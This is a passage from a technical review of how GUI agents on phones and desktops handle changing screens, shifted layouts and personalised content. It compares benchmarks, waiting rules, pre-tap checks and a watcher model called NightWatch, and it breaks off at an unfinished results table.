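The model changed its behaviour in the direction requested, but solved fewer tasks every time. Yao and colleagues conclude that it lacks the ability to judge what is worth watching, not just the instruction to do so. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and one wording of each instruction. The "watch more" result also fits their explanation poorly, since the model less often watched too little but still solved fewer tasks.

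Scores in a real app could differ. The replica has no recommendation system that reacts to the agent's behaviour, and all the videos and tasks are in Chinese. The human annotators in the comparison were co-authors of the study, so they may have been better at these tasks than ordinary users. None of the benchmark's three scores measures how quickly an agent responds.

### OmniGUI: adding sound and video on phones

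In LivingScreen, the agent has to find its own evidence. *OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier case, in which the model receives the right clip and only has to use it.

Ten experienced Android users carried out 709 tasks in 29 apps on physical phones while software recorded the screen, the sound and every touch. The tasks contain 2,579 steps. At each step, the model receives the current screenshot, the video and sound since the last action, and a list of the correct actions so far, and must predict what the person did next. As in the earlier tests on recorded screenshots, mistakes do not carry over to later steps.

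Gemini 3 Pro did best of the eight models, getting 63.6% of steps and 33.4% of whole tasks right. The best open model, Qwen3-Omni, got 32.3% of steps and 5.1% of whole tasks right.

Henry and colleagues also removed the sound and video to see how much they mattered. They had already sorted the tasks by whether a person could choose every action from the screenshots alone. The table gives the percentage of correct steps for tasks that needed sound or video and tasks that didn't, leaving out those where it was helpful but not essential.

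| Model | Sound or video essential: screenshots only | Sound or video essential: all inputs | Screenshots sufficient: screenshots only | Screenshots sufficient: all inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.9 | 57.9 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 25.6 | 29.4 | 38.5 | 34.4 |

The extra inputs helped all three models on tasks where those inputs contained essential information. With them, Gemini 3 Pro completed 33.2% of these tasks without error, up from 17.2%. Most of the gain came from the video. Removing only the video lowered the model's step accuracy on these tasks by 7.9 points, while removing only the sound lowered it by 2.0.

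When screenshots were enough, the two weaker models did worse with the extra inputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 9 points. Sending video at every step may therefore cost more and give worse results on ordinary pages. Gemini 3 Pro's step accuracy did not fall, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

An agent could still act wrongly when it had the right recording. In one task in the video app Vimeo, the agent had to tap "Share" when the narrator paused. Gemini 3 Pro correctly waited through the opening silence and the speech that followed, but it kept waiting when the pause came.

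OmniGUI probably makes this kind of task look easier than it is. Each clip ends just before the person acted, so the agent doesn't have to decide how long to watch or when to respond, as it would in live use.

### DynamicGUIBench: searching a recording for the right frame

An agent can also record everything and look for the important moment afterwards. The desktop study from which the first section took its missed error message tested this approach. In that study, Liu and colleagues built DynamicGUIBench, a set of 149 tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the email program Thunderbird. The tasks fall into four groups:

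- **Interrupting states:** a warning, failed login or other message blocks the work, and the agent has to deal with it.
- **Short-lived references:** the task depends on something recent, such as the last setting used, that the current screen may no longer show.
- **Lists that reorder:** the agent has to choose from an inbox, a feed or search results while the entries change.
- **Actions triggered by content:** something in a text, picture, video or subtitle tells the agent when or how to act.

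The DynamicUI agent records the screen and searches the recording before each action. It converts every frame into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, then groups the frames into three clusters by similarity. A model writes a caption for the frame at the centre of each cluster. Another model scores that frame's relevance to the task from 0 to 3, and its own confidence in the score from 0 to 100.

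If no frame reaches a relevance of 3, or no score reaches a confidence of 80, DynamicUI doubles the number of clusters and tries again:

$$C \leftarrow 2C \quad \text{if} \quad \max_c r_c < 3 \ \text{ or } \ \max_c \kappa_c < 80$$

Here $C$ is the number of clusters, $r_c$ is the relevance score of cluster $c$ and $\kappa_c$ is the confidence in that score. Suppose a recording shows a login page for 20 seconds and an error message for half a second. With three clusters, the few frames with the error may end up in a cluster whose central frame shows only the login page. With six or twelve, they are more likely to form their own cluster. The search stops when it finds a good enough frame or reaches a maximum number of clusters. The agent receives about three frames on average.

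DynamicUI has two further parts. One compares the agent's stated intention with what its action did and corrects the record if they differ. The other is a separate model that reviews progress and suggests what to do next.

The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, with and without DynamicUI. The group sizes are estimates from the published percentages.

| Group | Tasks (approx.) | Without DynamicUI | With DynamicUI |
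|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interrupting states | 16 | 25.0 | 43.8 |
| Short-lived references | 85 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Lists that reorder | 22 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| Actions triggered by content | 26 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| All tasks | 149 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

DynamicUI solved about ten more tasks in all. It solved three more of the tasks with interruptions, two more of those with reordering lists and one fewer of those with content triggers. The differences in these three groups are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

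Frame selection accounts for only part of the improvement. On its own, it raised the overall score from 15.1% to 17.4%, and adding GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, to review progress raised it to 20.8%. When Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed its own work instead, the full system scored 11.3%, less than the plain agent. Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4-mini as a reviewer without the selected frames, so some of the gain may come from a better model's advice.

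Even with DynamicUI, the agent failed more than three quarters of the tasks. The comparison included OpenAI's older o3 (8.7%) but not the strongest commercial agents of 2026, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. Searching a recording lets an agent read a warning that has disappeared, but even a better model couldn't use the recording to press an "Undo" button that is already gone.

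### "Open the third post"

When a feed changes, an instruction can seem to refer to a different post. Suppose a user is looking at posts by Anna, Ben and Carla, in that order, and tells the agent to open the third post. Before the agent takes its first screenshot, two new posts arrive at the top, so Anna's post is now third and Carla's is fifth. An agent that counts posts from the top of the screen will open Anna's, although the user almost certainly meant Carla's.

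An agent that chooses by position selects whatever post is now at a given place in the list, whether it records that place as "third", a screen coordinate or an element number. To choose by content, the agent turns "the third post" into a description, such as Carla's photo of a bicycle, and looks for that post wherever it has moved. This requires knowing what the feed looked like when the user spoke, so it won't work if the harness takes its first screenshot after the feed has changed.

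An agent should not always track an item by its content. A user who asks for the top story every morning wants whatever is at the top that day. A user who asks for the cheapest flight wants neither a fixed place nor a fixed item, so the agent has to compare prices again whenever the results change. Some requests are ambiguous, such as "Reply to the latest message", which could mean the one on screen when the user spoke or one that arrived a moment later. The agent should probably ask before sending anything.

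A description can also match more than one item, because people repost the same picture and shops list the same product several times. The agent then needs another detail, such as the author or posting time. If the post has disappeared, the agent should report that instead of opening the closest match.

Long feeds cause a similar problem with counting. Suppose an agent has to summarise the first 20 posts and scrolls down five at a time. If three new posts arrive at the top and push the rest down, its next screen may repeat three posts it has already read. If the agent tracks its progress by counting screens, it will count those posts twice and stop too early. It can recognise the repeats by keeping a list of each post's author and opening words.

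An agent that chooses what to tap by its content can still act on an outdated screen. In a messaging app, a new message from Ben can push Anna's conversation down just before the agent taps it, and a private reply could then go to the wrong person.

DynamicUI solved about five of the 22 reordering tasks in DynamicGUIBench, while the same model solved about seven when Liu and colleagues gave it a single frame sampled from the recording. One earlier view of the list may be enough to work out what moved, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show which method works better.

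## Why do agents miss buttons when the layout changes?

A layout can also change before the agent takes its first screenshot, for example when the user chooses a larger font or an update moves the app's search bar. Agents still tap the wrong place in these cases, and timing can't explain it, because the screenshot is up to date and nothing moves while the agent chooses an action.

### Four causes of layout change

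People change their phone's font size, pixel density (which sets how large everything appears), colour theme and orientation. Developers redesign their apps, and many run A/B tests, which show different users different versions of a page. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, warn that an agent that relies on a website's current look could fail after the next redesign. Apps also fill the same page with different content for each user, and a banner, a new message or a sponsored result can push everything below it down.

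The effect of a layout change depends on how the agent chooses its target. It can predict coordinates from a screenshot, pick an element number, or replay a script of actions recorded in an earlier run.

| Cause | Coordinates predicted from a new screenshot | Element number | Recorded script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font size, pixel density or rotation | The model has to find the button in an unfamiliar place | A new list works, but an old number may now belong to another element | Saved coordinates miss, while a saved label works if the button is still on screen |
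| Dark theme | The button is in the same place but looks different | No change | Coordinates and labels still work, but a search for a saved picture of the button may fail |
| App update or A/B test | The model has to recognise a redesigned button or find it on another page | Numbers can differ between versions | The script fails if the app has moved, renamed or removed the button |
| Personalised content | Menus stay in place, but the items in a list differ | The same number can mean a different item for each user | The script opens whatever this user has at that position |
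| Inserted item | The model can adjust if the screenshot shows the new item | Numbers below the new item go up | The script taps the new item or one that has moved into the target's place |

As with changing feeds, element numbers and saved coordinates identify only a place, and a label can match more than one button. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), which describes a desktop agent system, concludes that neither a label nor a position in the accessibility tree can prove that an element is the same one as before. It also discusses CUA Driver, another desktop tool, which instructs agents to get new element numbers before they act. On phones, *PrecogUI* renumbers the elements after the screen rotates.

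### How a larger font makes a tap miss

Suppose the basket page of a food delivery app has 20 lines of text, each 40 pixels high, directly above the "Pay" button. The button runs from 1,300 to 1,440 pixels below the top of the screen, so its centre is at 1,370.

The user then switches to a larger font. The large-font setting that Liu and colleagues used in AndroidReality multiplies the text size by 1.35, which would make each line 54 pixels high. If pictures and spacing stay the same, the top of the button moves down by

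$$20 \times 40 \times (1.35 - 1) = 280 \text{ pixels}$$

The button's label also grows by 14 pixels. The button now runs from 1,580 to 1,734 pixels, and its centre is at 1,657. A tap at the old centre lands 210 pixels above the button, on the fourth line of text from the bottom. If that line is the delivery address, the app may open a page for editing it.

A recorded script that saved the old position will make this mistake every time. A script that looks for the label "Pay" will find the button, and so will an agent that picks the button's number from a new list. The larger font can also push a button off the screen. If "Pay" had started 2,200 pixels down on a screen 2,400 pixels high, it would now start at 2,480, and the agent would have to scroll to reach it. Some apps avoid this by fixing the button to the bottom of the screen.

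An agent that predicts coordinates from the new screenshot should tap near 1,657. It might still miss because the model has learned to associate the button with a certain part of the screen, because the agent does not check the screen again after a miss, or because it relies on an outdated element list.

### Do models expect buttons in their usual places?

Liu and colleagues argue that display changes move elements out of the regions where models have learned to expect them. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B went from solving 56% of a small group of tasks to solving none when the display was made slightly smaller and the pixel density was reduced to 85% of normal. These scores are consistent with the explanation, but they don't measure where the agent expected the buttons to be.

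GUI-Perturbed tests the idea more directly, though only on websites. Wang and colleagues took 390 steps from recorded web tasks. At each step, a model gets one screenshot and one instruction and has to click the right element. They prepared four versions of each page: the original, one zoomed out to 70%, one with smaller text, and one with a new visual style and the buttons in random order. They also wrote two instructions for each version, a direct one that names the target ("click the Submit button") and a relational one that describes where it is ("click the button above Email").

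The three models tested have 7 billion parameters each, are all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and differ only in their later training. The table shows the percentage of clicks that hit the target, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
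| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |

Zooming out lowered every score by 3 to 8 points. All the drops were statistically significant except Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on direct instructions. If an agent needs ten correct clicks in a row, a fall in accuracy per click from 91.0% to 84.9% cuts its chance of success from about 39% to 19%.

Wang and colleagues saw models click where the target had been before the zoom, and concluded that the models had memorised positions instead of learning what the elements do. Smaller buttons may be a simpler explanation for part of the drop in performance. At 70% zoom, a button has 49% of its original area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss.

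The results for shuffled buttons are also hard to reconcile with memorised positions. If models relied on them heavily, moving the buttons should have done consistent harm. Instead, the shuffled and restyled pages turned 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits, and only one of 12 comparisons showed a significant change. Zooming out produced 485 new misses and 241 new hits. Each change altered the outcome of about 15% of clicks, but only zooming out did clear harm overall. (Some of the shuffled buttons may have moved only a short distance, which would make this a weaker test.)

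The type of instruction mattered much more than the zoom. On the original pages, the models scored 27 to 56 points lower when the instruction described the target's position instead of naming it. They seem to find buttons mainly by matching words in the instruction to words on the screen. If so, a layout change should cause more trouble when a button has no text, or when several buttons have the same text.

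On Android, moving elements seems to hurt agents more than recolouring them. In *VenusBench-Mobile*, Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents the same 20 tasks in the normal set-up, with a dark theme, and on a tablet held sideways. The average success rate, calculated from their results, was 19.4% in both the normal set-up and the dark theme, but 11.1% on the tablet. With only 20 tasks, each failure lowers an agent's success rate by 5 percentage points. A tablet can also show parts of an app that a phone hides, so the agents may have faced new elements as well as rearranged ones.

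*Hi-Agent* (2025) describes a failure by DigiRL, an older agent whose training runs had all started from the home screen. When a test started from the list of all apps, DigiRL couldn't find the Chrome browser, opened Contacts and kept repeating its mistakes. Hi-Agent, which uses one model to set the next subgoal and another to find the right place on the screen, completed the task. DigiRL's failure is consistent with memorising button positions, but this is a single example from the paper that introduced Hi-Agent.

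### What happens after the first miss?

An agent can recover from a missed tap, because the next screenshot shows that nothing happened. In AndroidReality, however, agents often kept tapping the button's old coordinates.

In one run, GUI-Owl-7B had to move an X to the corner of a grid by pressing on-screen arrows. It correctly chose "Right", but its tap missed the button in the altered layout, and it repeated the same tap until it ran out of steps. Liu and colleagues then added a check that, after three identical taps, prompted the agent to try another target or route. With this check, the agent completed the task.

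The comparison suggests that repeating the tap turned a small error into a failure, but one run can't show how common this is. The check is part of a larger recovery module that reduced GUI-Owl-7B's failures from 60 to 50 out of 116 tasks, but that result is for the whole module and doesn't show how much the check contributed.

The repetition may have been partly due to Liu and colleagues running the models with very little randomness. A model that received almost the same screenshot again would therefore tend to give almost the same answer.

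A failure to check the screen again also can't explain the agent's first miss, because the agent had already received a screenshot of the new layout when it chose that tap.

### Do agents believe an outdated element list?

Some agents receive an element list as well as a screenshot, and the two can disagree. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow the list or the screenshot, using 735 questions about web, phone and desktop screens. In one example, the screenshot shows a control labelled "Reservations", but the researchers changed its label in the page's code to "Budget Truck". The model has to choose the correct label.

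Their main measure, the perception-fusion gap, separates this problem from poor eyesight:

$$PFG = \frac{n_{\text{list}}}{n_{\text{seen}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of questions that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone, and $n_{\text{list}}$ is the number of those questions for which it gives the list's wrong answer when it receives both the screenshot and the list. A model that reads 100 labels correctly and then follows the list on 40 of them has a gap of 0.40.

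From the screenshot alone, the seven models correctly answered 85 to 93% of 120 questions about website text. The gap ranged from 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.75 for InternVL3-8B. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.51, so it gave the wrong answer to about half of the questions it could answer from the screenshot.

The error also occurs on pages that nobody has altered. Zhang and colleagues collected 225 natural mismatches from 38 live websites. Some arose when a clock, counter or ticker updated after the software captured the page's code but before it took the screenshot. On these outdated items, models followed the old value up to 88% of the time. In live multi-step tasks, agents that began with one such error recovered in at most 3% of cases.

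Android's element lists contain many errors of this kind. Zhang and colleagues cite a check of older Android screens in which human annotators found that 10.6% of the listed elements had no valid counterpart in the picture. The lists for 37.4% of the screens contained at least one such element.

These results make it plausible that an agent would also accept an old position from a list, but the questions did not test this. The effect was strongest for text, and the more capable models mostly relied on the picture to identify icons and types of control. An outdated list also cannot explain the misses in GUI-Perturbed, VenusBench-Mobile or AndroidReality, where the models worked from screenshots and the more likely causes are learned positions and inaccurate aim.

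### Coordinates and element numbers in RealGUINoise

RealGUINoise allows a rough comparison between agents that choose coordinates and agents that choose elements. Wu and colleagues added 42 kinds of disturbance to interactive copies of real websites and to five open-source Android apps. GPT-5.5 judged the runs, and it agreed with people on task completion in 94% of a sample.

The researchers sorted the disturbances into four groups. The table shows the relative loss in success and how much the agents changed their routes, as a multiple of the undisturbed run's length.

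| What the disturbance affects | Relative loss in success (%) | Change in route |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appearance | 16.0 | 1.15 |
| Timing | 35.3 | 1.06 |
| Response to actions | 23.1 | 0.80 |
| Meaning of the content | 26.7 | 0.96 |

Changes in appearance reduced success the least but altered the agents' routes the most, possibly because agents often missed a target at first and then found another way to finish. These changes included cookie notices and promotions as well as font changes and rotated screens, so the results do not isolate the effect of layout.

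The three agents that choose screen coordinates lost 6.6%, 10.1% and 12.5% of their successes when the appearance changed. The three that choose interface elements lost 20.0%, 41.4% and 62.5%. Phone agents had the highest loss in each group, Mobile-Agent-E in the first and AppAgent in the second, and both used the same model.

This pattern is consistent with agents being misled by element lists that no longer match the screen. But the agents also differ in how they plan, check their work and recover, and Wu and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. The phone results also rest on very few tasks. Losses of 12.5% and 62.5% would result from losing one and five tasks out of eight.

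### The same request on ten users' phones

With personalised content, an app's buttons can stay in place while the items around them change. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, first examined this in FingerTip 20K, a collection of recordings from people's own phones. They tested six open models on 103,199 steps from 83 users. On average, the models' success rate was 4.9 points lower on screens containing text that appeared for only one of the app's users. Those screens also involved different tasks, so the personal content may not have caused the difference.

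For a controlled test, Park and colleagues filled simulated versions of ten apps, including Spotify, Reddit and WeChat, with content for ten fictional users. Each app has three task templates, such as opening a post in the home feed. The target is either an item every user has or one from the user's own content, and the instruction either names it or describes it, as in "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". This gives 120 tasks per user and 1,200 in total.

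Park and colleagues report two success rates. Average success is the share of all 1,200 tasks that an agent completes. The all-success rate is the share of the 120 task types that it completes for all ten users.

Suppose two agents each attempt 120 task types for ten users. Agent A completes the same 60 task types for every user and always fails the other 60. Agent B completes all 120 for five users and none for the other five. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but A's all-success rate, the share of task types completed for every user, is 50% and B's is zero.

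| Model | Average success (%) | All-success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 53.7 | 21.7 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53.4 | 25.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (thinking) | 49.5 | 16.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 48.5 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 47.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5 | 22.5 |

MAI-UI-8B completed 53.4% of tasks on average, but it completed only 25.8% of task types for every user (its all-success rate). The difference comes from tasks that it completed for some users but not others. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B has a higher average than UI-TARS-1.5-7B but a lower all-success rate.

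The all-success rate is a strict standard that can only stay the same or fall as testers add users. As in D-GARA, ordinary variation between runs could also lower the score, but Park and colleagues turned off random sampling in the models, which should limit this.

The six models' average success rate ranged from 43.8% for one user to 53.1% for another. When every user had the same target and instruction, the gap between the best and worst users was 6.9 points. The gap was 13.6 points when the target came from the user's own content, but some of those targets may have been harder to find.

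Park and colleagues divided each task into subgoals, such as opening a list and then selecting an item, to see where the agents failed. The agents' success rate on subgoals was 12 points lower on screens with personalised content than on screens that were the same for everyone. This gap probably overstates the effect of personalisation, because the shared screens mostly require pressing a menu button, while the personalised ones often require finding one item among about 20. That would be harder even if every user had the same list.

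Agents often chose the wrong item, especially before the right one had come into view. In one run, Qwen3-VL-30B was given the exact title of a Reddit post to open but opened one with a similar title instead of scrolling further. In another, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B was given the exact title of a video but selected the wrong one, even though the right one was already on the screen.

Gong and colleagues apply a similar standard to changes in settings and wording. To pass one of their 20 tasks, an agent must complete it in the normal set-up, with the dark theme, on the tablet, with a reworded instruction and with an instruction in Chinese. The best agent, which combines Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B, completed 25 to 35% of the tasks in each version but only 15% in all five. MAI-UI-8B completed 15 to 30% in each version but no task in all five.

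## How can an agent tell when the screen is ready and whether a tap is still valid?

In every step, the harness has to choose when to take the next screenshot after an action. It also has to make sure that the screen still matches the screenshot the agent used to choose a tap before it performs that tap. The table lists the main remedies for these timing problems, from simplest to most complex.

| Remedy | What the harness does | Main cost | Typical error |
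|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | Pauses for a set time after each action | Idle time on fast pages | Takes a premature screenshot of a slow page |
| Waiting for stillness | Compares frames until the pixels stop changing | A short delay after every change | Stops too early when loading pauses, or too late when an animation keeps playing |
| Readiness detection | Has an image model judge whether the page has finished loading | Repeated model calls, and training data | Overlooks small signs of loading |
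| Frames from between steps | Adds recorded frames and notes to the agent's next input | More input and processing per step | Leaves the current tap as it is |
| Check before the tap | Compares the screen with the agent's screenshot | One more screenshot per tap | Cancels a good tap because something harmless moved |
| Continuous watching | Runs a small model while the agent thinks and waits | A second model running all the time | Interrupts useful reasoning, or misses a change that matters |

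### Fixed waits

Most harnesses simply pause after each action. Su and colleagues found that pauses in the official agent scripts for the desktop benchmark OSWorld range from 0 to 10 seconds. No single pause length suits every page. In their own runs, half of the screens settled within 1.22 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15.8 seconds.

Ikeura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WaitLens*, measured how much time agents spend waiting when they test the phone apps of Meituan, a Chinese company that offers food delivery and hotel booking. The agents waited 20 seconds after every action because some test phones and connections were slow. In 468 recorded taps on four low-end phones, the median page was ready after 6.97 seconds. Waiting took up 42.3% of the measured time, and 62.9% of that waiting came after the page was ready.

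Su and colleagues give a formula for the average cost of a fixed wait:

$$W_{\text{fix}} = \int_0^{t_{\text{fix}}} G(x)\,dx + c\,\bigl(1 - G(t_{\text{fix}})\bigr)$$

Here $t_{\text{fix}}$ is the length of the wait, $G(x)$ is the share of pages that are ready within $x$ seconds, and $c$ is the time lost when the agent works from a premature screenshot. The integral is the average idle time, which was 12.58 seconds per tap at Meituan. About 1% of pages there were still not ready after 20 seconds. A wait of 6.97 seconds would have cut the idle time to 3.5 seconds or less, but half of the screenshots would have been premature.

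If the wait is too short, an agent may act before the screen is ready, a problem that developers of app-testing software met before GUI agents existed. *Efficiency Matters* (Feng, Xie and Chen, 2022) tested three programs that tap through Android apps to test them. With a wait of 200 milliseconds, 17 to 32% of the screens on which the programs acted were still loading or changing. For one program, a one-second wait reduced the share from 17% to 8%, but the program got through less than half as many screens.

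The phone agent in *PrecogUI* combines short waits, such as 200 milliseconds, with retries when a page is slow or blank. This saves time on fast pages, but if a tap on "Place order" has registered and the confirmation is slow to load, a second tap could place the order twice.

### Waiting until the pixels stop changing

A harness can instead compare successive frames and continue once the screen stops changing. Feng and colleagues tested a version that compares the frames' brightness patterns and treats the screen as steady when five frames in a row are at least 99% similar, which takes about a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second.

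A screen can stop changing before it has finished loading. An app may draw its menu, pause while the server responds, and only then show the list. In the earlier example of the late banner, the payment page is still for two seconds before the advertisement loads, so under this rule the harness would accept a screenshot that shows "Pay" in its old place. If a video or an animated advertisement keeps playing, the screen may never be still even after the page has loaded, and the harness waits until it reaches its time limit.

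To compare waiting rules, Feng and colleagues replayed the steps that lead to 18 known crashes in 12 Android apps. If a rule let the script tap too early, the crash might not happen.

| Waiting rule | Crashes reproduced (of 18) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed wait, 200 milliseconds | 8 | 13.0 |
| Fixed wait, 1 second | 16 | 20.8 |
| Five similar frames | 17 | 22.9 |
| Android test framework, waiting for all page resources | 18 | 31.3 |
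| AdaT, an image classifier | 18 | 15.9 |

In one failed replay with a short wait, the script tapped a button's listed position while the page was still moving. Comparing frames was more reliable than waiting one second but slower, partly because it requires capturing and processing several frames.

### Recognising a finished page

AdaT, which did best in that test, is Feng and colleagues' own method. It checks a single screenshot in about 43 milliseconds and lets testing continue if the page looks complete. They trained it on about 79,000 frames from recordings of Android apps.

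On new apps, AdaT scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and falsely reported finished pages. Feng and colleagues labelled the frames automatically with a stillness rule, so the score mostly shows that AdaT can predict the rule's label from one image. Some of its apparent errors were pages with videos, which the rule had labelled unfinished although they looked complete. AdaT also overlooked very small progress bars.

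The crash test is better evidence, and so is a trial in which a testing program explored 32 apps for ten minutes each. With AdaT, 89% of the screens the program acted on had finished loading, compared with 77% for a 200-millisecond wait and 92% for a one-second wait. The program also got through about six times as many screens with AdaT as with the one-second wait. AdaT never waits longer than a second, which may partly explain the 11% of screens that hadn't finished loading.

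A single screenshot can be ambiguous. In a music app that Ikeura and colleagues recorded, a playlist's header appeared 1.25 seconds after the tap and the songs appeared 0.25 seconds later. A screenshot taken between the two could look like an empty playlist. Their WaitLens system therefore gives a 2-billion-parameter model the screenshot from before the action, the current screenshot and a strip of recent frames to judge whether the screen is ready. The harness continues once the model has output "ready" a set number of times in a row, or when the original waiting time runs out.

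Soon after a tap, few earlier frames exist, so a model could learn to treat a short strip of frames as "not ready" without looking at the page. To prevent this, Ikeura and colleagues added training examples with the frames spaced differently, so that the strip's length no longer indicated whether the page was ready.

WaitLens judged readiness correctly 86.1% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the same model without this training. When it wrongly judges a page ready, the agent gets a screenshot taken too early. On recordings from Meituan, WaitLens cut the waiting after a page was ready by 95% compared with the 20-second wait. If that waiting again averaged about 12.6 seconds, about 0.6 seconds would remain. The researchers replayed recordings, so the results do not show whether agents would complete more or fewer tasks.

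### Adding frames from between the steps

Even with better waiting, the agent can't see the screen while it thinks. AOI, Li and Shi's system described in the section on streamed content, captures some of what the agent misses. It samples the screen about three times per second and skips a frame if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. The agent's next input can include up to five of the frames it keeps, along with transcribed speech and the agent's own notes.

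On 100 browser tasks with changing pages or sound, AOI raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 38% to 82%. Part of this gain came from giving the model a list of the page's buttons and fields and a clearer record of earlier steps, which together raised the rate to 57% on their own. The frames AOI chose added one point without the agent's notes and ten points with them. Five methods of choosing frames scored almost the same, between 56% and 58%.

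Observation takes Claude about 12 seconds per task with AOI, compared with 2.5 seconds without it. In browser games, where speed matters most, Claude's successes fell from five in ten to two in ten with AOI.

AOI also does nothing about a tap that the agent has already chosen. If the late banner loads while the agent is thinking, the agent sees the recorded frames only at the next step, after its tap has landed on the advertisement. Su and colleagues tested AOI on 49 of the browser tasks, without sound or the list of buttons. It scored 37.4%, slightly below the ordinary agent's 39.5%.

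### Checking the screen just before the tap

To stop a stale tap, the harness has to look again before sending it. Xu built such a check for desktop agents and called it PUSV (pre-execution UI state verification). It takes a new screenshot before each click and cancels the click if any of these conditions holds:

- The 160-by-160-pixel square around the target has a structural similarity below 0.92, where 1 means identical.
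- More than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere on the screen have clearly changed.
- A new window has appeared with a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

Xu reports that the check takes less than a tenth of a second and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. In Su and colleagues' set-up, however, it added 1.4 seconds to each click it checked.

The 30 trials ran on an Ubuntu desktop where less than 0.05% of the pixels changed per second. Phone screens often change more. On a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the 0.2% limit is about 5,200 pixels, or a square 72 pixels wide. A small animated icon could exceed it, and a rotating promotion could make the harness cancel nearly every tap. The check also misses invisible changes, such as a button that looks the same but now does something else.

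### Why did PUSV score below no check at all?

Su and colleagues ran PUSV on the same 49 browser tasks from DynaCU-Bench. Each agent attempted every task three times. PUSV scored 33.3% with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary agent, and 32.0% with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 34.7%.

Most of the loss with MiMo came from live dashboards, where PUSV's success rate fell from 70.4% to 51.9%, and short-lived notifications, where it fell from 36.7% to 20.0%. Together, these two groups had ten fewer successful runs, compared with nine fewer overall.

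Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. Suppose an agent is about to press "Acknowledge" on a dashboard when a number elsewhere changes. The click is still correct, but PUSV cancels it and the agent has to choose an action again. By the time it has done so, the number has changed again. With a notification, the extra processing can use up all the time the agent had left.

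This explanation is convincing, but the size of the loss is uncertain. When Su and colleagues reran the ordinary two-second wait with their own control software, it scored 33.3%, the same as PUSV.

### NightWatch: watching all the time

NightWatch, Su and colleagues' monitoring system, replaces the comparison of pixels with questions about what has changed. A model with 0.8 billion parameters, which they call the watcher, answers these questions but never chooses an action for the task. The system works as follows:

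1. The harness captures ten frames per second and looks for noticeable changes, ignoring tiny ones such as a blinking cursor.
2. When the screen changes, the watcher receives the agent's last screenshot, recent frames and a close-up of the part that changed. If the agent has already chosen an action, the watcher also receives a description of it.
3. The watcher answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as "Is the same element still there?" Each answer comes with a probability.
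4. Fixed thresholds turn these probabilities into one of three interventions.

| Intervention | When it can happen | What triggers it | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | While the agent is thinking | A new dialog, error or page, with a probability of at least 50% | Stops the model and starts the step again from a new screenshot |
| Void | Just before an action | A missing, covered or changed target, or a new dialog, with a probability of at least 80% | Discards the action and starts the step again |
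| Wake | After an action | A still screen that the watcher considers settled, with a probability of at least 99%, and probably not loading | Takes the next screenshot |

In the banner example, the watcher should classify the banner as an advertisement and let the agent keep thinking. Before the tap, the watcher would compare the area around "Pay" in the old and new screenshots and find the advertisement there. The harness would then cancel the tap, and the agent would choose again from the new page. If the same banner appeared at the bottom of the page and moved nothing, the tap could go ahead, whereas PUSV would cancel it in both cases.

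Su and colleagues trained the watcher on recorded runs, labelling a frame as settled if nothing noticeable changed during the following second. The watcher therefore had to learn to predict which still screens were about to change again. In one check on recordings kept out of training, it recognised 183 of 196 settled screens within 0.3 seconds of an action and wrongly classified one of 201 unsettled screens as settled.

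NightWatch allows at most two interrupts and two voids per step and waits at most ten seconds after an action, so that a constantly changing page doesn't block the agent.

### How much time does NightWatch save?

Su and colleagues define the time wasted in step $k$ as

$$W_k = (t_{k+1} - t_k^{\text{rdy}})^+ + c\,(P_k + S_k)$$

Here $t_k^{\text{rdy}}$ is when the screen is ready after the action, and $t_{k+1}$ is the time of the next screenshot. The plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero. $P_k$ is 1 if that screenshot is premature, $S_k$ is 1 if the action was stale, and each is 0 otherwise. $c$ is the time lost to either mistake. If a page is ready after 1.2 seconds and the harness takes its screenshot after 3 seconds, the step wastes 1.8 seconds. If the page needs 5 seconds, the screenshot is premature and the step wastes $c$.

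The experiments measured this cost from the logs instead of choosing a value for $c$. The total included idle time, discarded reasoning, and steps in which bad timing left an action with no visible effect. It did not include the cost of a stale tap that opens the wrong page, because that tap has a visible effect. On a phone with many ads, this measure could miss the most serious mistakes.

The table shows the results with MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 OSWorld tasks, with three runs per task.

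| | Ordinary agent | With NightWatch |
|---|---:|---:|
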